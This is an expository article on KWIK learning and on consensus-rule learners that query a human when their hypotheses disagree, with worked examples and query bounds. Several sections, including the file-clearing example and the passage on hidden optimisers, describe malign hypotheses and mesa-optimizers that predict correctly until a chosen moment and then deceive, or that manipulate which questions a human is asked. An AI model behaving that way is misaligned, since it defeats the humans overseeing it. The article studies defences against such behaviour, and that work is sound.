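# Learners that query a human when their plausible hypotheses disagree

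## What the learner does and why it was proposed

A learner that queries on disagreement is a program that predicts what a human would answer or do. If all the hypotheses it still considers plausible make the same prediction, it acts on that prediction. Otherwise, it asks the human and learns from the reply. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formalized the idea as the KWIK framework, with reinforcement learning in mind. Some years later, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, adopted the idea because they wanted a learner that would not make even one disastrous mistake.

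Suppose a program clears old files from a scientist's disk. For each file, it has to predict her answer to the question "May I delete this?" It starts with four hypotheses, each a rule that predicts her answer for every possible file. Hypothesis A predicts yes whenever a second copy of the file exists. B predicts yes if a second copy exists and the file is more than a month old. C predicts yes if a second copy exists and the file is not a photograph. D predicts yes for anything older than six months. Each hypothesis has a prior weight, which is its share of belief before any data. Suppose also that B is the true hypothesis, meaning that it always predicts the scientist's answer correctly. Its prior weight w is 0.2, and the learner does not know that B is true.

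| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Round 1: installer, one year old, copy exists | Round 2: raw measurements, two years old, no copy | Round 3: signed contract, five years old, no copy | Posterior weight after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | yes | no | no | 0.50 |
| B (true) | 0.2 | yes | no | no | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | yes | no | no | 0.17 |
| D | 0.4 | yes | yes | (struck out) | 0 |
| What the learner does | | deletes | queries; she answers no | keeps | |

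In round 1 all four hypotheses predict yes, so the program deletes the installer without asking. It gets no answer from the scientist, so the weights stay the same. In round 2 D predicts yes and the others predict no, so the program leaves the file alone and asks her. This is a query, which the literature also writes as "don't know" or ⊥. She answers no, which contradicts D and removes it from the version space, the set of hypotheses that no answer has yet contradicted. The program then divides the remaining weights by 0.6 so that they again add up to one. The results are posterior weights, or shares of belief after the data so far. In round 3 D would have predicted yes again, but it has been removed. The other three all predict no, so the program keeps the contract without a second query.

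D had the largest prior weight of the four. A program that simply followed its favourite hypothesis would have destroyed the measurements. The cautious program was right in all three rounds, and it still does not know which of A, B and C is true. It will not need to know until a file turns up on which they differ, say a copy made yesterday. The rule it follows is a consensus rule: act only if all the hypotheses that the learner still takes seriously agree, and otherwise query. (When a human's answers vary from day to day, one answer seldom refutes a hypothesis outright, and the learner has to decide by posterior weight which hypotheses to take seriously.)

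All of this depends on B being among the hypotheses. If the scientist in fact wants to keep every installer, then all four hypotheses were wrong in the same way in round 1, so the learner deleted the file without warning. The realizability assumption rules this out by requiring that the true hypothesis be among those considered.

D is merely crude, but a hypothesis can also be malign, meaning that it predicts correctly until a moment it selects, then predicts falsely in order to cause some effect. For example, a program in D's place might predict exactly as B does for months, until the measurements come up, and then predict yes because their loss would serve some purpose. No amount of testing on earlier files would distinguish it from B. The consensus rule still handles it the way it handled D. Its false prediction differs from B's, which triggers a query, and the scientist's answer removes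 it. The learner never has to work out which of its hypotheses are malign.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

The usual guarantees in machine learning limit average error, so a learner trained on examples from some source will rarely be wrong on new examples from the same source. The wiki page *Reliable prediction*, last edited in March 2016, argues that such bounds are too weak where the later data may not resemble the training data and one mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe. For example, a file-clearing program that errs once in ten thousand files will make about a hundred wrong deletions in a million, and the bound does not limit which files those are. Random errors will mostly hit files that nobody misses, but errors produced by a malign hypothesis will hit the files that matter most.

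Even a bound on the total number of mistakes can make a system that gets little feedback look better than it is. *Handling adversarial errors* considers a learner that receives feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. Each "mistake" in the theorem then corresponds to an average of 100 bad decisions, only one of which is corrected, so a bound of ten mistakes permits about a thousand bad decisions.

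How much this matters depends on the stakes. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a low-stakes regime, in which no single action is catastrophic and good average performance suffices, from a high-stakes regime, in which the worst case has to go well too. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) draws a similar distinction between environments that restart and those that do not. A driving program can learn by crashing only if it gets a new car after every crash. Another of the paper's examples is a program that emails potential clients in place of a sales representative. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation will capture everything that clients want.

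Better supervision during training does not by itself prevent failures afterwards. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler pointed out that a system with a perfect training signal can still behave flawlessly throughout training and then fail. He added that a very intelligent system with some influence over the world could probably do irrecoverable harm in a few actions.

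A hypothesis might predict accurately until a moment when an error would do the most harm. This worry arises when a learner's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs. Some programs make predictions by simulating a whole world, and that world might contain beings who work out that someone is using the program's output to forecast a human, and who want to influence what happens next. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described this case in *Active learning for opaque predictors* and called such errors exotic. He also thought worst-case guarantees were worth trying to prove even if one set the exotic errors aside. That seems right, since a guarantee that covers the worst possible timing of an error holds whatever the reason for that timing.

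### Questions that the learner picks and questions that arrive

Much of the later work in alignment grew from a problem described in Christiano's post. He imagined a predictor that assigns 50% probability to the intended model of the world and 50% to an adversarial simulation. The two might disagree in only a very few strategically chosen situations. Human feedback on any one of those situations would eliminate the simulation, so the task is to get that feedback before the false predictions do damage.

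In his longer statement, *An open theoretical question relevant to AI control*, a predictor answers 100,000 questions each day, and a human has time to answer only one. A day is bad if any of the predictions is unacceptable. Over any sequence of data, the predictor's total log loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what then happens, is at most 10 bits worse than that of some predictor that is good enough. If the human answers a random question each day, there could be 1,000,000 bad days (100,000 times 10). If the predictor keeps an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, at least a thousandth of which are good enough, then asking the human the most contentious question each day reduces this to at most 1,000. Christiano did not think any strategy could do better than about 1,000 in the worst case, where many equally likely models each make exactly one idiosyncratic prediction.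 He wanted a method for predictors whose hypotheses are not open to inspection.

Asking about the most contentious question is active learning, the standard method for learning from few human labels. The learner requests the answer that will teach it most. A known problem is that the most ambiguous inputs are often strange, and as *Reliable prediction* notes, the human may end up facing weird questions instead of informative ones. This becomes dangerous when some hypotheses are malign, because a question designed to manipulate its reader can itself do harm. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, written in reply to Christiano, observes that an "evil" predictor could deliberately disagree about a weird question so that the system would ask the human that question.

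The remedy in that post is to take the choice of questions away from the learner. Questions arrive one at a time, and the system handles each before it sees the next. It checks whether the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly. If they do, it passes the question to the human, returns the human's answer, and scores every predictor against it. Otherwise, it returns the consensus prediction. A single predictor can no longer determine what the system asks. It can only exploit questions that come up in the ordinary course of work, and these are unlikely to be harmful to ask.

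So the learner decides only whether to answer each input or query the human. It cannot seek out the few inputs that would settle a disagreement among its hypotheses, so the disagreement may remain unresolved for years until the right input arrives. This does no harm in the meantime, as long as the system's actions depend only on the inputs that have come up.

In comments on the scheme, Christiano doubted that last condition. In the systems he had in mind, the answer to one question depends implicitly on the answers to many others. For example, to estimate how many 100-bit prime numbers there are, a person might ask the predictor how many begin with 10 and how many begin with 11. Each of these questions splits again, forming a tree. A bad prediction far down the tree can spoil the answer at the top, even though no human was asked the lower question. The reply was that a search can start from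 the top and follow any disagreement down to the subquestion that causes it, provided that every question in the tree is safe to ask. Christiano accepted this, but he still wanted a way to produce troublesome questions ahead of time, which a learner cannot quite do if it waits for its inputs.

Some authors also classify the waiting kind of learner as active learning. *Reliable prediction* more precisely places KWIK within online selective sampling, where inputs arrive one at a time and the learner chooses which answers to request. Its example has 100 experts, one of which predicts well. For each question, the learner collects a probability from every expert. If the probabilities from all the experts that have done well so far are within a small tolerance of one another, the learner outputs one of them. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, sees the human's answer, and rewards or penalises the experts accordingly.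 Over time, every expert either predicts well or is no longer counted among those that have done well.

### From ambiguous tanks to hidden optimisers

In 2016 the idea became part of a formal research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed "inductive ambiguity identification" as the first of eight research problems. They explained it with an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well because the Soviet tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the American ones under cloud, and it has learned to measure brightness. "The user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness" fit the training pictures equally well. The goal is a classifier that, when shown an American tank in bright sun, detects that the two hypotheses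 disagree and asks a human.

Taylor and colleagues wanted unusually strict guarantees, such as a promise that after some period the system makes "zero significant mistakes", so they passed over several established methods. Conformal prediction, for instance, outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, which they judged insufficient where a single error could be highly undesirable. Most active learning theory assumed either very simple hypotheses or test data from the same distribution as the training data. The second assumption fails as soon as the world changes in response to the system. For example, the Soviets might hear about the classifier and start to disguise their tanks. KWIK learning came closest to what they wanted, since it allows the inputs to arrive in any order. They acknowledged that it requires realizability and, for efficient algorithms,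 a very simple class of hypotheses.

Michael Cohen made the boldest claim for the approach in 2021, when he presented his paper with Hutter and Nanda to alignment researchers under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that is itself an optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one its training was meant to instil. *Inner alignment*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, defines the problem as making the two objectives match, and gives the example of evolution, which produced humans who enjoy sex and use contraception. Cohen claimed that a learner can avoid giving out predictions that a mesa-optimizer has corrupted if it asks for help whenever plausible models disagree about the probabilities of the human's actions. His theorem concerns a program that imitates a human demonstrator. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator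 in charge throughout, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge, and so limits what a hidden optimiser could bring about.

Cohen explicitly assumed realizability and did not claim that mesa-optimizers would be easy to eliminate in practice. His learner also updates its weights over hypotheses exactly as probability theory prescribes. One commenter granted that this ideal case was relevant but thought that most of the danger lies in how neural network training departs from it.

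Other replies concerned the number of queries. With four hypotheses about a scientist's files, the learner needs at most three queries, because each one rules out at least one hypothesis. A class rich enough to contain an exact model of a human has vastly more members, and the true hypothesis may start with a tiny prior weight, so it is unclear how many queries the learner would need before it could mostly work alone. It is also unclear what a malign hypothesis could still achieve, beyond determining when the learner stops to ask, if each of its false predictions triggers a query for as long as the learner consults the true hypothesis.

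## The KWIK framework

The KWIK framework measures a learner by how many queries it makes, and requires that every answer the learner gives be correct. Li and colleagues developed it from work on programs that learn by exploring. One of these, Rmax, estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state of its environment to another. It records which estimates rest on enough data and seeks out the states where they do not. Other exploration algorithms with good guarantees kept the same kind of record. Li and colleagues wanted to specify exactly what the predictor in such a program must achieve, so that any other predictor that met the requirements could replace it.

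### The protocol

The learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each a function from inputs to outputs, and two numbers, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment knows all of these too. It picks one hypothesis from the class as the target, which is the true hypothesis for that run, and keeps it hidden. The choice is adversarial, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst target the environment could pick. Then these steps repeat:

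1. The environment picks an input, again adversarially, and shows it to the learner.
2. The learner either gives an answer or outputs ⊥.
3. If it answers, the answer must lie within ε of the correct output. One answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure. The learner gets no feedback in this case.
4. If it outputs ⊥, it sees the label, which is the correct output or a noisy observation of it, and learns from that.

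A learner succeeds at this task if the probability of a failed run is at most δ and the number of ⊥ outputs in a run never exceeds a limit B(ε, δ), the KWIK bound. Ideally B is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and whatever parameters describe the class. (The bound on ⊥ has to hold even if the target lies outside the class, although the answers may then be wrong.)

The failure probability δ covers the whole run, however long it is. With δ = 0.01, a learner that answers a million inputs has at least a 99% chance of getting every answer right to within ε. This is much stronger than a 1% error rate, which would allow ten thousand wrong answers. When the labels contain no noise, δ can often be zero.

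B limits the number of queries but not their timing, so a learner that has asked nothing for a year may still make a query.

Because the inputs are adversarial, the KWIK guarantee holds for every sequence of inputs, including those that depend on the learner's earlier answers. For example, when the file-clearing program deletes one of two copies, the remaining copy may turn up later as a file with no copy, so the program's own deletions have changed the mix of files it sees. The guarantee still applies, and nobody has to work out how the deletions affect later inputs. An exploring agent needs this guarantee because its actions determine which states it visits next.

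### PAC learning, mistake bounds and a forerunner

Twenty years before KWIK, Rivest and Sloan's *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988) required a learner to either be right or admit ignorance. It started from PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1984. A PAC learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. It then produces a rule that, with high probability, gives the right answer on all but a small fraction of new inputs from the same distribution, but the rule gives no warning when it is wrong.

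Rivest and Sloan wanted the learner to produce a program that outputs yes, no or "I don't know". They called a learning algorithm reliable if the program's yes and no answers are always correct. A program could meet this requirement by always outputting "I don't know", so they also required the program to be useful with high probability, meaning that it outputs "I don't know" on only a small fraction of inputs from the distribution. Their example was the tax-law concept of a dependent. The learner doesn't need to know whether an orphaned great-great-great-granddaughter counts as a dependent, but it should recognise that it doesn't know.

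Rivest and Sloan had the learner keep the whole version space and answer by consensus. This works for simple concepts, where the list of candidate rules stays short. For complicated ones, a teacher breaks the concept into parts and teaches one part per lesson. In each later lesson, the learner uses only the examples on which its candidates for every earlier part agree, because otherwise it doesn't know the values of those parts. Unlike in the KWIK protocol, the final program can identify which part of the concept caused an "I don't know", and the learner can then ask the teacher for more examples of that part.

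The weakness is in the usefulness requirement, which keeps "I don't know" outputs rare only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. If the distribution changes, the program's yes and no answers are still right, but there is no limit on how often it declines to answer.

KWIK limits the number of refusals without assuming a distribution over the inputs, an approach it takes from mistake-bound learning, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1987. In that model, an adversary picks the inputs, and the learner has to answer every one and finds out whenever it is wrong. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes.

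| | PAC | Reliable and useful | Mistake-bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | fixed distribution | fixed distribution | adversary | adversary |
| When the learner sees labels | on examples at the start | on examples at the start | after each mistake | after each ⊥ |
| What the guarantee limits | share of wrong answers | share of "I don't know" | number of mistakes | number of ⊥ |
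| Wrong answers | a small share | none | a limited number | none, except with probability δ |

Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses wherever it would have output ⊥. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015), a survey of learners that may decline to answer, shows that it then makes at most as many mistakes as it would have made queries. Any mistake-bound learner can be converted into a PAC learner for the same class. The reverse conversions do not work in general.

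A class that can be learned with few mistakes may still require exponentially many KWIK queries, as one of Balsubramani's examples shows. The inputs are strings of n bits, and each hypothesis answers yes to exactly one string and no to all the others. A mistake-bound learner can answer no until it makes a mistake, which reveals the yes string, so it is wrong at most once. A KWIK learner cannot risk a wrong answer, so it must query every new string that might be the yes string. In the worst case, it needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries. With 20 bits, this is 1,048,575 queries, compared with one mistake. Li and colleagues show an exponential gap for another class, conjunctions of yes/no features.

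KWIK's strict requirement can be justified when a single mistake would be disastrous. Suppose each string is a command and "yes" means "this command would destroy the system". The mistake-bound learner's one mistake is then to approve the destructive command. Avoiding that mistake requires the million queries when the class contains no other information about which command is destructive.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) makes the same point in terms of penalties. If the learner saw the label in every round, KWIK would be the case where a wrong answer has an infinite penalty and an abstention has a finite one, so any finite number of queries would be better than an error. Where answers are exact, showing the learner every label would change little, because a KWIK learner answers only when it already knows the label.

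Other models also let a learner request labels, but they tolerate errors. In selective sampling, as Li and colleagues use the term, the learner requests labels with a probability that changes over time, and the guarantee covers the expected number of mistakes. Such an algorithm would fail as a KWIK learner the first time it got an answer wrong. The 2008 paper left open whether these algorithms could be modified to meet the KWIK conditions.

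### A learner that knows which costs it knows

Li and colleagues illustrated the framework with an agent that repeatedly travels through a small network from the same start to the same goal. Each edge of the network has a cost vector of three numbers, which the agent knows. The cost of crossing an edge is a weighted sum of its three numbers, with the same three weights for every edge. (The numbers could be distance, climbing and tolls, and the weights the cost per unit of each.) The weights are (1, 2, 0), but the agent does not know them, and it sees the cost of an edge only when it crosses it. The agent aims to minimize the number of trips on which it fails to take the lowest-cost route.

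| Route | Cost vectors of its edges | True cost | Cost if the weights were (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | four of (1, 1, 1), two of (0, 0, 1) | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | four of (1, 1, 1), one of (1, 0, 0) | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | four of (1, 1, 1), one of (0, 1, 1), one of (0, 0, 0) | 14 | 14 |

(The paper first gives the bottom route's cost as 15, but its own derivation arrives at 14.)

The agent starts with the middle route because it has the fewest edges. It observes that an edge with vector (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with vector (1, 0, 0) costs 1. The weights (1, 1, 1) are a natural choice for ordinary regression because they fit these observations perfectly. These weights predict costs of 14, 13 and 14 for the three routes, so the agent takes the middle route again. It only repeats observations that the weights already fit, so the estimate never changes, and the agent keeps taking a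 route that costs 13 when another costs 12.

A learner that tests for linear dependence instead checks whether the observations so far determine an edge's cost, whatever the weights are. The vector (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2. The bottom route therefore costs exactly 14, and the agent can rule it out without taking it. However, no linear combination of the two observed vectors gives (0, 0, 1). The observations fix the first weight at 1 and the sum of the other two at 2, but they don't determine the third weight, so the learner outputs ⊥ for that edge.

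The agent assumes the unknown cost is zero, which lowers its estimate for the top route to 12 and makes the route worth trying. On the second trip it observes that the edge does cost zero. It can now solve for all three weights, and it takes the top route from then on, having made one suboptimal trip.

With vectors of d numbers, the same reasoning limits the suboptimal trips to d. If costs are never negative, zero is the lowest cost an unknown edge could have. So when the agent picks a route on which it knows every cost, no other route can be cheaper. If the route has an unknown edge, the agent learns the cost of a vector that is linearly independent of all the earlier ones, which can happen at most d times in d dimensions.

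In this example, the agent responds to ⊥ by seeking out the unknown edge, which is sensible when the worst outcome is an expensive trip and the next trip starts afresh. The file-clearing program instead leaves the file alone and asks the scientist. The KWIK definition covers both responses because it requires only that the learner see a label after ⊥. The program's safety therefore comes partly from outside the learning theory, from a human who can supply the label without anyone trying the dangerous action.

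### What noise does to the number of queries

The agent in the network saw exact costs, but a person's answers are often noisy. The simplest model of a noisy answer is a toss of a biased coin. There is only one input, and the learner must output the coin's probability of heads, p, to within ε. One query would be enough if it revealed p, but each query reveals only a single toss.

The coin-learning algorithm outputs ⊥ for the first T rounds, works out the share of heads p̂, and gives p̂ as its answer ever after. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, shows how large T has to be:

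P(|p̂ − p| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Tε²)

The failure probability must be at most δ, so it is enough to have 2·exp(−2Tε²) ≤ δ. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives 2Tε² ≥ ln(2/δ), and therefore

T ≥ (1/(2ε²))·ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first factor is 200 and the second is ln 200, or about 5.3. About 1,060 queries therefore suffice. This number is much more sensitive to ε than to δ. Halving ε to 0.025 raises it to about 4,240, while making δ a hundred times smaller raises it only to about 1,980.

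If the coin stands for a person who sometimes answers yes and sometimes no to the same question, the learner makes all of these queries about that one question. The derivation also assumes that the answers are independent, which is unlikely when a person hears the same question a thousand times.

Li and colleagues extend this method from one coin to a whole environment. Every combination of a state, an action and a next state gets its own coin, whose bias is the probability of that transition. With k coins, the learner allows each a failure probability of δ/k, so that the chance of any of them failing is at most δ. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 coins. At the same ε and δ as before, each coin needs about 2,260 queries, roughly twice as many as a lone coin, for a total of about 900,000. The total is so large mainly because the learner cannot use what it learns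 about one coin to predict another. Most efficient reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time worked in essentially this way.

Linear functions let a learner carry over what it has learned, as in the network example. Without noise, the KWIK bound for a linear function of d variables is d. With noise, Strehl and Littman's algorithm in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* achieves a bound of about d³/ε⁴, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the bound rises from 3 to about 270,000.

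Part of the reason is that the learner has to average out noise, as it did with the coin. Another is that linear combinations can magnify errors. Suppose the learner has seen noisy outputs for (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), and the next input is (0, 1). Without noise, it could subtract the first output from the second and multiply by 100 to get the exact answer. If each output may be off by 0.1, the answer may be off by 20. The two vectors are linearly independent but nearly parallel, and an adversary can choose inputs like these.

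Strehl and Littman's algorithm therefore answers only if enough earlier samples are close to the current input and the earlier samples are suited to a least-squares estimate, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. Otherwise, it outputs ⊥.

The bound also depends on how powerful the adversary is. Balsubramani reports a bound of about d/ε² for noisy linear regression against an oblivious adversary, one that cannot adapt its inputs to what the learner does. In the example, that would be 300 instead of 270,000. Both figures are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gap is unavoidable. The smaller bound is of little use when the learner's own actions affect its inputs, which is the situation the framework was designed for.

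There is also no general method for extending an exact solution to noisy labels. Li and colleagues describe a learner that has to predict the distance from any input point in the plane to an unknown point. The first label places the unknown point on a circle, the second leaves at most two candidates, and the third identifies the point if the three inputs do not lie on one line. While two candidates remain, the learner can already answer for any input that is equally far from both. Three queries are therefore enough, even though there are infinitely many hypotheses. For the noisy version of this problem, Li and colleagues knew of no bound in 2008.

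### Combining KWIK learners

A designer may know only that the function describing the human belongs to one of several classes, each with its own KWIK learner. The union algorithm runs all k learners on each input. If they all give the same answer, the algorithm outputs it. If any learner outputs ⊥, or if two answers differ, the algorithm outputs ⊥ and receives the label. It then passes the label to the learners that output ⊥ and discards those that gave a wrong answer.

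Two kinds of event can cause a query. Either some learner output ⊥, which learner i can do at most Bᵢ times, or the learners disagreed, in which case at least one of them is wrong and drops out. Since the learner for the class that contains the target never drops out, the second kind of query happens at most k − 1 times. The KWIK bound of the union is therefore

B = (k − 1) + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₖ.

The paper states the result with 1 − k, evidently by mistake, since its proof gives k − 1. If each class contains a single hypothesis, no learner outputs ⊥ and the bound is k − 1, which is three for the four file-clearing hypotheses, as before.

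Li and colleagues give an example with two classes of functions on the number line. In the first, the output is the distance from the input to an unknown point c. In the second, it is any straight-line function of the input. Each class has a KWIK bound of 2. The first input is 2, with label 2, and the second is 8, with label 4. Neither learner can predict either label, so the union algorithm queries both. The first learner can now determine that c = 4, the only point at distance 2 from 2 and distance 4 from 8. The second can fit the line through the two observations, which has slope 1/3. The third input is 1. The first learner answers 3 and the second answers 5/3, so the algorithm outputs ⊥ and receives the label, 3. It removes the straight-line learner, whose answer was wrong, and makes no more queries. The bound allows 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 queries, but three are enough because both learners use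 the first two labels.

With noisy labels, one observation can no longer prove a learner wrong. The noisy union algorithm runs each learner at precision ε/4 instead of the required ε. When two learners give probabilities within ε of each other, it answers with the midpoint. The midpoint is at most ε/2 from either answer, and the correct learner is at most ε/4 from the truth, so the error stays below ε. When they differ by more, the algorithm outputs ⊥ and adds to each learner's running total of squared errors. After enough disagreements, it can discard the learner with the larger total.

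Telling two learners apart can take many disagreements when there is noise. The paper's calculation gives (8/ε²)·ln(3/δ), or about 18,250 disagreements for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, whereas one would be enough without noise. This figure applies to learners whose probabilities always differ by barely more than ε. By the same inequality, two learners whose probabilities always differ by 0.5 would need only about 180 disagreements. Learners with closer predictions take more disagreements to tell apart, but their errors are also smaller.

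For k learners, the number of queries due to disagreement grows roughly as (k/ε²)·ln(k/δ), in addition to the queries the learners make themselves. Li and colleagues applied this result to environments whose state consists of many variables, when the agent does not know which variables influence which. They treated each possible pattern of influence as a class with its own learner, which uses coin learners to estimate the probabilities as if that pattern were correct. A noisy union then eliminates the patterns that predict badly.

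## Acting only on unanimity: the cost in queries

The consensus rule is simplest when the class has finitely many hypotheses and the human's answers contain no noise. Li and colleagues call this form the enumeration algorithm. The file-clearing program followed it in all three rounds. It answered when every hypothesis in the version space agreed, and otherwise it queried the human and removed every hypothesis that the reply contradicted.

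The algorithm is never wrong. It strikes out a hypothesis only for contradicting a correct answer, which the true hypothesis never does, so the true hypothesis always stays in the version space. If the version space is unanimous, it agrees with the true hypothesis. (If realizability fails, the version space may eventually become empty, but the algorithm may have given wrong answers long before that.)

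Each query removes at least one hypothesis, because two hypotheses that disagree cannot both be right. The true hypothesis is never removed, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses makes at most |H| − 1 queries. For the four file-clearing hypotheses, the limit was three.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n patrons. A fight breaks out whenever one of them, the instigator, is present and another, the peacemaker, is not. The owner does not know who these two are and wants to predict, for each group that turns up, whether there will be a fight. Each hypothesis names one instigator and one peacemaker, so there are n(n − 1) hypotheses, or six for patrons A, B and C. In the table, A/B means that A is the instigator and B the peacemaker. The true hypothesis is C/B.

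| Who is in the bar | Remaining hypotheses that predict a fight | What happens | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A/B, A/C | no fight | B/A, B/C, C/A, C/B |
| A and B | B/C | no fight | B/A, C/A, C/B |
| B | B/A | no fight | C/A, C/B |
| B and C | C/A | no fight | C/B |

The owner has now identified both people with four queries and without seeing a fight. If C had come alone on the first night, the fight would have removed four hypotheses at once, and one more query could have decided among the rest. The bound allows five queries, but no order of nights takes that many, because any first query in this bar removes at least two hypotheses.

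The owner could instead memorize the outcome for each possible group, which requires no assumption about instigators or peacemakers. With 20 patrons there are 1,048,576 groups, and the owner might have to query every one. With 380 hypotheses, enumeration needs at most 379 queries.

### Following the majority instead

If the learner is allowed to make mistakes, it can learn from a large class much faster. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, described the halving algorithm, which he traced to work from 1972. It applies to questions with two possible answers. The algorithm keeps the same version space as enumeration, but it always gives the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses predict, and then finds out whether it was right.

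When the halving algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the hypotheses in the version space were wrong, and the algorithm removes them. A class of |H| hypotheses can shrink by half at most log₂|H| times before only the true one is left, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. For a million hypotheses, log₂|H| is about 19.9, so the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, whereas enumeration may need up to 999,999 queries.

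The mistake bound is logarithmic because the learner predicts by majority vote. A learner that followed one hypothesis at a time could make as many as |H| − 1 mistakes, since each mistake might eliminate only the hypothesis it was following.

A query can remove half of the version space if the hypotheses are evenly split. The least useful queries are those where 999,999 hypotheses predict one answer, one predicts the other, and the human's reply removes only the one. The halving algorithm predicts with the majority instead of querying, so on these inputs it makes no mistake when the majority is right, and when the majority is wrong it makes one mistake and is left with a single hypothesis.

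Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, worked out the best possible trade between mistakes and queries for any class of yes/no hypotheses. Their analysis lets us write the two worst cases side by side. Let V be the version space and V[x, y] the part of it that predicts answer y for input x. Let G(V) be the number of mistakes that the environment can force on the best learner that always guesses, and Q(V) the number of queries that it can force on the best learner that is never wrong. Both are zero when V contains one hypothesis. Otherwise, for finite classes,

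G(V) = 1 + maxₓ min_y G(V[x, y])

Q(V) = 1 + maxₓ max_y Q(V[x, y])

where x ranges over the inputs on which V disagrees. In both cases the environment picks the worst input. The learner that guesses can then choose its guess so that, if it turns out wrong, the remaining hypotheses can cause as few further mistakes as possible. This gives the minimum in the first formula. The learner that queries commits itself to nothing, so the environment can give whichever answer leaves more queries to come. This gives the maximum in the second. Li and colleagues had asked in 2008 whether some measure of a class could determine its KWIK bound, and for yes/no answers without noise, Q is such a measure.

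### Why a cleverer learner would not help

For some classes, enumeration needs all |H| − 1 queries. Suppose the scientist allows the program to delete any file above a certain age, and the program considers 1,000 hypotheses: delete everything older than 0 days, older than 1 day, and so on up to 999 days. The true cutoff is 0 days. If the first file is 999 days old, only the last hypothesis predicts that she wants to keep it. The program queries, she says it can delete the file, and it eliminates that one hypothesis. The next file is 998 days old, and the query again eliminates only one hypothesis. If the files keep arriving in this order, the program makes 999 queries.

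The learner has to ask so many questions because of the order of the files. A program that could choose which files to ask about would start in the middle of the range and find the cutoff with 10 questions. The alignment proposals favor, for safety, a learner that waits for its inputs, so it can't choose its questions this way.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give a sufficient condition for this worst case in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010), a paper on how far a learner can reduce its queries by accepting a few mistakes. The bound |H| − 1 is exact if every set of two or more hypotheses has an input on which exactly one member differs from the rest. The age limits meet this condition because, in any set of them, the hypothesis with the highest limit differs from the others on a file of exactly that age.

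No other never-wrong learner can make fewer queries than enumeration. Suppose two hypotheses fit every answer so far and differ on the next input. As far as the learner can tell, either may be true, so any answer it gives would be wrong in one of the two cases. A learner that must never be wrong therefore has to query at every disagreement, and enumeration queries only then. Zhang and Chaudhuri's optimal algorithm follows the same rule once it has made all the mistakes it is allowed.

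Balsubramani reports a similar result for learners that train on random examples from a fixed distribution. Any rule that is certain never to err must abstain wherever the unanimity rule does, but unanimity requires far fewer queries in this setting. Balsubramani quotes a bound under which a learner with 1,000 hypotheses and 100,000 random training examples will, with 99% confidence, abstain on at most 0.7% of new inputs. Like Rivest and Sloan's usefulness requirement, the bound holds only while the distribution stays the same.

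The gap between queries and mistakes can be exponential in the length of the inputs, as it was for the single-point functions, each of which returns yes for exactly one string. Conjunctions behave similarly, but they look less contrived and are among the simplest rules people write. A conjunction returns yes if every condition on some list holds, like the rule that a file may be deleted if a second copy exists and the file is more than a month old. For conjunctions over n yes/no features, Li and colleagues give a limit of n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries.

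The limit on mistakes comes from a learner that says no whenever it is uncertain. It starts with 2n conditions: for each of the n features, one requires the feature to be present and one requires it to be absent. It answers yes only if an input meets every remaining condition. No input can meet them all at first, so the learner answers no until that turns out to be a mistake. It then removes the n conditions that this input failed. Each later mistake leads it to remove at least one of the n that remain, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

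Grouping the features into n/2 pairs shows why queries are so much more numerous. There are 2^(n/2) conjunctions that require exactly one feature from each pair, and 2^(n/2) inputs that have exactly one feature from each pair. Each of these inputs satisfies exactly one of these conjunctions. On these inputs, the conjunctions are therefore single-point functions, and a never-wrong learner may need 2^(n/2) − 1 queries. With 40 features, that is 1,048,575 queries, compared with 41 mistakes.

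### The lone dissenter who is right once

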